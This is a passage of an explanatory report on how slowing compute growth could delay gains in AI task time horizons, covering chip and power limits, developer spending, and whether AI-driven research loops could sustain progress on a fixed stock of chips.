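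The points levelled off somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained the Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on the same text, so the largest had relatively little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss. This raised R² to 0.949. At the resulting slope of 0.454, ten times as much compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.

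The 30 points provide less evidence than 30 separate models would, because the same model appears once for each benchmark. Both model families also date from 2024, before developers spent much compute on reinforcement learning. The paper does not present the test as decisive.

The slope also implies that algorithmic efficiency grew about 3.5-fold a year, close to an earlier estimate from a different method, but the 95% interval runs from 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

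### The delay under OpenAI's spending plan

Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research spending from 2018 to 2025, partly from its tax filings. To convert dollars into FLOP, they guessed which GPUs OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how efficiently it used them. For the years to 2030 they used OpenAI's spending forecasts, which *The Information* reported in September 2025, and they assumed that growth would then continue at the 2029–2030 rate. In this projection, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

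If compute growth slows, the 50% time horizon reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, a one-month horizon arrives seven years later than it would on the old trend.

The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months until the end of 2027 and every 21 months after that. A milestone three doublings away when growth slows arrives 42 months late, and one six doublings away arrives 84 months late. A model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, so it needs more doublings to reach one month.

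The delays would be longer if the levelling-off in the test is real. A curve that allows for diminishing returns fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. With that curve, the forecast delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% reliability is seven years instead of two.

### What happens if chips stop getting cheaper

OpenAI's plan is in dollars, but the model's input is in FLOP. Whitfill and colleagues convert dollars to FLOP by assuming that the compute a dollar buys will keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. The forecast therefore depends on chip design and manufacturing as well as budgets.

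In its 2024 study of scaling, Epoch AI estimated that FLOP per dollar doubled every two years, or grew about 1.4-fold a year. If spending doubles every year, compute then grows 2.8-fold. If FLOP per dollar stalls, compute grows only twofold, and the growth rate of the horizon falls by about a third:

ln 2 ÷ ln 2.8 ≈ 0.67

The table assumes that spending doubles yearly and that the horizon doubles every seven months when compute grows 2.8-fold. The last column gives the time needed for the horizon to grow from 16 hours to one month of work (about 170 hours).

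| Yearly change in FLOP per dollar | Yearly growth in compute | Doubling time of the horizon (months) | From 16 hours to one month of work (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% rise | 2.8-fold | 7.0 | 24 |
| 17% rise | 2.3-fold | 8.5 | 29 |
| No change | 2-fold | 10.4 | 35 |
| 10% fall | 1.8-fold | 12.3 | 42 |

The 17% row uses the rate at which single chips might improve once shorter number formats stop helping, and assumes that chip prices stay the same. Performance per dollar could also fall while memory and packaging prices are rising. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the historical improvement at about 30% a year but reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Developers with long contracts presumably avoided much of that increase.

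Peak FLOP also does not capture all of the improvement in chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its eight-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Faster memory and better software can raise the number of tokens a dollar buys even if FLOP per dollar stalls. Such gains help reinforcement learning more than they help pretraining.

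### Spending has grown faster since the forecast

The slowdown had not begun by late 2026. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled each year, from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

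In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. FLOP per dollar improves by 30 to 40% a year, so tripling spending each year roughly quadruples compute.

OpenAI's plans for 2027 suggest slightly slower growth. It expects its data centres to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, power will grow 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold. If chips improve at the same rate, compute would grow about 3.3-fold a year, and the model would predict that the horizon grows 13% more slowly.

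### Time horizons have also grown faster

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) updates the measurements and confirms the old trend over the whole period since 2019, with the time horizon doubling every 196 days. But the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024.

Part of the change comes from METR enlarging its collection from 170 to 228 tasks. This lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. The 89-day figure also predates METR's March 2026 correction of a statistical mistake.

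The acceleration is a problem for the compute model. When the horizon's doubling time fell from 196 days to 89, its annual growth rose from 3.6-fold to 17-fold. OpenAI's compute grew fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, which is far too little to explain that rise if the horizon always grows in proportion to compute.

Reinforcement learning may explain the difference. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a forum post, predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. A developer that raises this share from 1% to 30%, for example, increases its reinforcement learning compute 30-fold on top of any growth in total compute, but it cannot repeat that increase because the share cannot exceed 100%.

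It is hard to tell whether growth in AI time horizons has slowed yet. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements in May 2026, it warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest.

The next table shows how the choice of trend changes the number of months until the 50% horizon reaches one month of work. The calculation starts from a 16-hour horizon in May 2026 and assumes that both trends arose while compute grew fourfold a year.

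| Yearly growth in compute from then on | With the trend since 2019 | With the trend since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 22 | 10 |
| 2.5-fold | 33 | 15 |
| 1.4-fold | 90 | 41 |

If compute keeps growing fourfold for now, AI reaches the one-month horizon between early 2027 and early 2028, and a slowdown starting in 2028 would come too late to delay it. The paper's forecast of 2033 therefore looks outdated, but its reasoning still applies to harder milestones, such as tasks that take a person a year, or one-month tasks at 80% reliability.

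### Epoch AI's 2024 study of scaling to 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether the compute used in the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year. It estimated four limits on that growth separately and concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030.

| Limit | Largest feasible run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
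| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI expected power to become the tightest limit, followed by chips. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, whose training drew 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large, but the study assumed that chips would become four times as energy-efficient, that eight-bit training would save another factor of two, and that runs would last three times as long:

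27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 gigawatts

Four-bit training could lower the power requirement further. Nvidia's four-bit recipe is estimated to run 1.6 times as fast as eight-bit training. At that speed, the run would need about 3.5 gigawatts, provided the chips draw no more power.

Some companies now plan to expand faster than the 2024 study expected. It assumed that AI data centres in the United States would have about 30 gigawatts in 2030 and that the largest company would control a third of that, or about 10 gigawatts. OpenAI hopes to pass 10 gigawatts in 2027, though not necessarily all in the United States. Total American capacity, however, is growing more slowly than the study expected. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts in January. If half of them were in the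 United States, the share that Epoch AI assumes in a later study, American AI capacity was a little over 5 gigawatts, compared with 6.5 at the 2024 study's growth rate.

Chip production has grown strongly. The study forecast that the number of AI chips made each year would grow by 30 to 100% and the speed of each by 44%, which together give 1.9- to 2.9-fold growth in new computing capacity. Epoch AI now measures about 2.5-fold growth a year since 2024. TSMC's plans at the time implied 84,000 to 90,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026, while recent reports put the figure at 106,000 to over 130,000.

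A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI will have that many in late 2027 if its compute keeps growing fourfold a year. But it could not use them all for one run, because it also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers.

Data is still the most uncertain limit. At the study's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would train a model with 41 trillion parameters on about 820 trillion tokens, compared with the 33 trillion DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. The study estimated that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of text, and that images and video could add roughly 400 trillion. It left out text written by AI models, which now generate large amounts of it during reinforcement learning.

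Latency limits training because a model has to finish one batch of text before it starts the next, and larger models take longer per batch. Developers can put more text in each batch, but beyond a certain size the extra text teaches the model little. The study assumed servers with eight GPUs and suggested larger ones as a remedy. Nvidia's current systems link 72 GPUs, so training runs can probably now grow larger before they reach this limit.

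The largest training runs seem to have kept up with the trend of fourfold growth a year. The largest run in 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so fourfold growth would give 2 × 10²⁶ in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used more than twice that. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* instead compares the peak speed of training clusters. By its figures, peak speed grows 3.55-fold a year, from 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the cluster that trained GPT-4 in 2022 to about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. Developers publish little about their newest models, so outsiders can't tell how large the 2026 runs were.

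### Will growth slow from 2027?

Even a feasible training run needs funding years in advance, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (September 2025) predicts that compute growth will slow for this reason. A developer can rent a few thousand GPUs almost at once, but a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build, and a new chip factory takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of waiting. Investors want to see what one generation of AI earns before they pay for the next, so longer waits slow the growth of compute. Epoch AI expects these delays to postpone a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035.

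So far investors have been less cautious than this argument assumes. The article put the growth of OpenAI's spending at 2.2-fold a year, but the spending then tripled. According to the article, developers could keep increasing their training compute for another year or two by taking chips from other uses, so a slowdown in total compute might not immediately affect the largest training runs.

Training runs also can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI finds that their duration has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and will reach nine months around 2027. Developers usually do better to wait for better chips and methods than to train for longer than that. If runs stopped getting longer, annual growth in training compute would fall from fourfold to about 2.9-fold unless developers used more chips. However, this need not slow the horizon's growth as much in Whitfill and colleagues' model, since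 shorter runs free chips for experiments.

The leading developers' share of the world's compute looks like a harder limit to avoid. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of it at the end of 2025. If their compute grows fourfold a year and the world's threefold, a 20% share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. To sustain fourfold growth, companies would then have to raise spending on chips and data centres nearly threefold a year, assuming FLOP per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, they would spend over $8 trillion in 2029.

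Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, by contrast, argues that compute, investment and energy use could all keep growing on trend until 2030. It lists a change in investors' mood, strict regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons this growth might slow.

Money does not seem to be the immediate obstacle to compute growth. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt raised for an expansion that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, and Broadcom agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stopped paying. The largest covered portion pays 5.75% interest. The $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support pays 8.5%, partly because those lenders are also repaid last.

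This example shows that a fast-growing company can borrow heavily with a supplier's help, but it doesn't show that the whole industry can. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the 2026 capital spending of the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion. In June, Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of five of them would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow or use savings to spend more.

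Yearly additions of computing capacity are very unlikely to keep growing 2.5-fold a year until 2030, because power is limited. Buyers added about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, bringing the total to 20 million. If additions kept growing at that rate, the total would exceed 2 billion by the end of 2030. Even if energy efficiency kept improving 1.28-fold a year, these chips would need roughly 400 gigawatts, not far below the average electricity output of the whole United States in 2023.

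Compute growth is therefore more likely than not to slow between 2028 and 2030. If it fell from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year at the leading developers, the model predicts that the time horizon would grow about a third more slowly. If spending on chips stopped growing, compute would eventually grow only as fast as FLOP per dollar improves. At that rate, 1.4-fold a year, the horizon would grow about three-quarters more slowly than with fourfold compute growth.

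### What the model leaves out

The second equation treats experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic progress. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add researchers, using an estimate that labour accounts for about two-thirds of the research input at OpenAI and a finding that its staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then lowers horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because staff grows much more slowly than compute and training compute still raises the horizon directly.

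That correction assumes that the researchers are people, which excludes the possibility that AI systems could do much of their work. In that case, algorithms might improve quickly even on a fixed number of chips, as Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues.

A more basic objection is that many things grew steadily between 2018 and 2025, including compute, spending and the number of researchers, so two straight lines on a logarithmic graph can't show which of them caused the horizon to grow. The tests on Llama and Qwen support the claim that more training compute lengthens the horizon when the method stays the same. But they provide little evidence of how fast methods would improve with less compute for experiments, and about half of the predicted slowdown depends on that.

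## AI that improves algorithms and chips

If AI systems did much of the research themselves, methods might keep improving even with little or no growth in compute. Developers already use AI to speed up training code and to design parts of new chips. Researchers disagree about whether such gains could keep leading to further gains if the number of chips stayed fixed.

### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three loops through which AI could speed up its own development. In the software loop, AI systems improve training methods, data and how models are run, and the resulting models do better research. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research and design work at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so each new chip performs more operations. In the chip production loop, robots build and run chip factories,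 and the extra chips train better AI, which designs better robots.

| Loop | Main delay | Room for growth in effective compute | Chance of accelerating on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 10¹²-fold | 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make a new stock of chips | 10⁶-fold | 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 10⁵-fold | 80% |

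The limits are very rough. For software, Davidson and colleagues suppose that the first AI to match top human experts takes 10²⁹ FLOP to train. They estimate that human learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, so matching its efficiency would cut training compute by a factor of 10⁵, and they guess that a further factor of 10⁷ is possible. Chips could improve about 100-fold with present technology, or a million-fold if they approached Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit. The limit on production assumes that all the energy comes from Earth.

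A loop accelerates if doubling the research input more than doubles the result, because the next doubling then comes sooner. For software, Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings per doubling of research, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. This is why Forethought, the organisation behind their essay, puts the odds for that loop at about even, leaving out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. For hardware, each doubling of research and development has historically produced about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. But part of that gain came from shorter number formats and tensor cores, which chipmakers can't repeat on the same scale.

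Davidson and colleagues may underestimate the delay before better chip technology takes effect. They estimate that factories can start on a new design within weeks and match the existing stock of chips in about a year. But TSMC works with its customers two to three years ahead, and AI would have to shorten that preparation too. In chip production, robots could make up for the shortage of construction workers, but TSMC would still have to wait for permits, and a new factory takes three to five years to reach full output.

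### AlphaEvolve and faster training code

The software loop has the most evidence so far. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in May 2025, improves programs by trial and selection. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, a programmer supplies a working program, some instructions and an evaluator that scores new versions. A language model proposes changes, and the system compiles and tests each one. It saves only the best correct versions to a database, which supplies the starting points for the next round. It keeps the collection varied so that the search does not get stuck on one idea.

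Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve made an important kernel, a small program that runs on the accelerator, 23% faster and thereby cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These two figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time:

5% × (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 1%

Even an infinitely fast version would therefore have saved at most about 5%. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average, according to Google Cloud. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a 1% gain equals just over three days of progress.

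Later systems achieve larger gains on individual programs. *MaxKernel* (2026) describes agents that write TPU kernels, measure where each one loses time and revise it. On a set of test programs, the agents' kernels ran an average of 1.62 times as fast as code from Google's standard compiler. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, points out that the room for such gains is small. A kernel that already runs at half the chip's peak speed can become at most twice as fast. As AI speeds up one part of training, the parts it can't improve take up a larger share of the remaining time.

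METR tested whether agents could keep finding improvements. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 steps by human contributors had made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% speed-up, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then let six AI models continue from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 each for computing and operating costs.

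The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. This counts against a strong software loop, because results in this contest are easy to evaluate, so the agents should have performed at their best. However, they started from a program that people had already improved dozens of times, so the easy gains were gone.

### AI in chip design and the dispute over AlphaChip

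AlphaEvolve also proposed a change to an arithmetic circuit, which engineers checked for correctness and put into an upcoming Google TPU. A year later, Google DeepMind (2026) described AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for optimising the next generation of TPUs. It also reported that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for what a cache should keep, work that had previously taken people months. These are the company's own accounts. Faster design also does not by itself shorten manufacturing.

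AlphaChip, an earlier Google system, caused a long dispute. It uses reinforcement learning to place the large blocks of a chip, such as memories, so that wires are short and congestion is avoided. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues reported that it took under six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those of human engineers. Google has since used it for several generations of TPU.

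Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, tested a public version of AlphaChip in 2023 and found that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, usually produced better layouts. AlphaChip's developers replied that the test had left out pretraining on earlier chips and used much less computing power. Google's chip designs are confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the original comparison. Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in its TPUs, which shows that they are good enough to manufacture, but not that they beat the best alternative.

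Chen and colleagues, including Mirhoseini, call for open datasets and standard benchmarks for chip design, which would help settle such disputes. In their roadmap, AI involvement at every stage of design is still a goal for the coming decade.

### Developers' figures on automated research

Most measures of AI's contribution to research in 2026 come from the developers themselves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects several of these self-reported figures:

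- Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive.
- The number of lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.
- In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, while models from 2025 had managed 50%.
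- OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

The last figure implies that the share had been below 1%, since it can't exceed 100% now. The median researcher's daily spending on coding agents also rose, from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 in late August, according to an OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026). At METR's rate of $150 an hour, $600 would pay for half a working day.

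These numbers show heavy use, but they are poor measures of scientific progress. Extra lines of code may be unnecessary, and researchers may spend more because their employer pays. People also tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated a gain of 1.4 to 2 times, well below Anthropic's figure of 4 times, though the two groups do different work.

### What happens when compute is fixed

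Even very productive AI researchers may need to test their ideas in training runs. Suppose research output depends on compute for experiments, K, and research labour, L, which people or AI can supply:

output = 1 ÷ (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

With K and L both at 1, output is 1. Doubling labour alone raises it to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.25) ≈ 1.33. As L grows without limit, the second fraction approaches zero and output approaches 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, so no amount of labour can more than double output while compute stays fixed.

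How low this ceiling is depends on how easily labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0.5 in the formula above. At σ = 2, the formula becomes

output = (0.5√K + 0.5√L)²

and output has no ceiling.

| Labour (compute fixed at 1) | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.3 |
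| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 266 |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is below 1, adding labour without adding compute can raise research output only up to a ceiling. Labour can replace compute when researchers think longer before choosing an experiment, or design one that tests several ideas at once. It can't if every idea needs its own large test, however carefully chosen.

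AI labour also runs on chips, so its quantity depends on how many chips a developer assigns to it and how efficiently the models run. When the stock of chips is fixed, every chip that runs an AI researcher is unavailable for experiments, and the AI workforce can keep growing only if algorithms improve.

People may also be a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI: it does more research per unit of compute, and it can take over tasks that only people could do before. If every project needs a fixed amount of each kind of work, and 10% of the work requires people, even infinitely fast AI can raise output at most tenfold. Halving the human share raises the limit to twentyfold, but making the AI more efficient doesn't change it. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training or experiments, so it can't be used to predict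 whether a lack of chips would stop progress first.

### Two opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies use much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, compute and labor are easy to substitute for each other. This method gave σ = 2.58, which implies no ceiling.

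Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by the number of experiments it could run near the size of the largest models, and estimated σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which labour can't replace experiments at all.

In a simplified example, the same data can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company uses 100 times as much of it per researcher. Compute use has risen far more than its price has fallen, so compute seems to replace labour easily. Now suppose that frontier models have also become 100 times as large. Each researcher can still run only the same number of frontier-sized experiments, and each experiment costs ten times as much relative to wages. The company still buys the same number despite the higher price, which suggests that researchers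 need them.

The data are not enough to determine which measure is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took up 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10%. Using the wrong ratio would not affect σ if the true ratio were constant, but a changing ratio could badly distort the second estimate. The first estimate also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute. With a different calculation it falls to 0.89, just below 1, so even the more optimistic model could have a ceiling.

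The answer matters for the software loop because ideas get harder to find. In the equation from the previous section, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. Whitfill and Wu replace E with the combined output of labour and compute. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when λ is greater than β, because AI's extra research then outweighs the growing difficulty. If σ is below 1, research output hits a ceiling while the difficulty keeps growing. Progress could then accelerate only if β were negative, so that each discovery made the next one easier, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

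### Are the loops self-sustaining yet?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* avoids having to know σ by asking how much a better model speeds up research in practice. The software loop sustains itself if

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1.

The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. It assumes algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year, so the return to research is 1. Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points, which corresponds to 6.5 in the formula. The remaining factor must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15, so each extra point on the index must make research about 15% more productive.

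For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If Anthropic's estimate of a fourfold productivity gain applies to this whole period, each point brought

ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.087,

or about 9%. The product of the three factors is then 0.56, so doubling algorithmic efficiency brings only a little over half a doubling of research effort. A self-sustaining loop would have needed a productivity gain of roughly tenfold over the same 16 points.

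The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from a staff survey and does not cover everything that research needs. But the 9% is an average, and recent points have probably added more than earlier ones. The threshold is also uncertain. The paper cites another estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when every kind of progress is included. With the same growth in research inputs, this would lower the threshold to about 7%, which would mean the loop already sustains itself.

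In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming. A self-sustaining loop might also remain narrow, with AI becoming much better at tasks a computer can check, such as speeding up code, but improving more slowly at work that has no clear test.

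### Small experiments and large ones

If researchers can learn enough from small experiments, a fixed stock of chips matters much less. Whitfill and Wu include this in their model. A company that can predict frontier results from runs a thousandth of the size can do 1,000 experiments with the compute of one large run. That fixed gain would speed up research, but the number of chips would still limit it. If AI systems kept getting better at such predictions, however, the number of useful experiments could keep growing with the same number of chips.

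The benefits of some methods, however, appear only in large or long training runs, as the MIT study of algorithmic progress and the four-bit training experiments found. A developer with a fixed stock of chips could run few such tests.

Researchers have made large gains on small, fixed targets. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. But the researchers who found these improvements had more and more compute for experiments.

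### If the chip supply stalls

Suppose compute and research staff stop growing while algorithmic efficiency, A, is tripling each year. Suppose also that each doubling of A makes further progress twice as hard but, by improving AI, doubles research effort r times. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(r − 1). The table compares different strengths of this feedback loop, r, with the ceiling from the earlier formula.

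| Effect of AI on research | Years to a tenfold gain | Years to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (r = 0) | 8.2 | 90 |
| Doubles research effort at once, then hits the ceiling | 4.1 | 45 |
| Current estimate (r = 0.56) | 3.6 | 14 |
| Just self-sustaining (r = 1) | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Davidson and colleagues' estimate for full automation (r = 1.2) | 1.7 | 2.7 |

If compute is a hard bottleneck, automated researchers bring a short burst of progress followed by a long slowdown. The slowdown would be less severe if frontier models also stopped growing, because frontier-sized experiments would then stop requiring more and more compute. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues in the previous section, which assumes no software-only loop, the time horizon would eventually stop growing.

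If labour can replace compute, a stall in chip production may have little effect on AI progress for several years. In the fastest scenario that Davidson and colleagues consider plausible, software improvements alone raise effective compute at least a million-fold, and the rapid phase lasts months. In a more moderate scenario, they raise it about a thousandfold, and progress then slows until better chips or more of them arrive. The gradual scenario has no software explosion, so a chip shortage would hold back progress from the start.

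If new methods helped only in very large runs, every row of the table would be too optimistic, because A could rise in the calculation while the models barely improved.

The current estimate of r = 0.56 suggests that progress would continue but slow noticeably within a few years. A tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency multiplies the time horizon by 2.8, based on the slope measured on Llama and Qwen. The horizon would then take about two years to double, compared with a few months recently. A modest increase in r would change the forecast considerably, and the NanoGPT test is one way to watch for this. If agents kept finding improvements as their budgets grew, instead of levelling off after a few thousand dollars, a shortage of chips would be much less likely to hold AI back.
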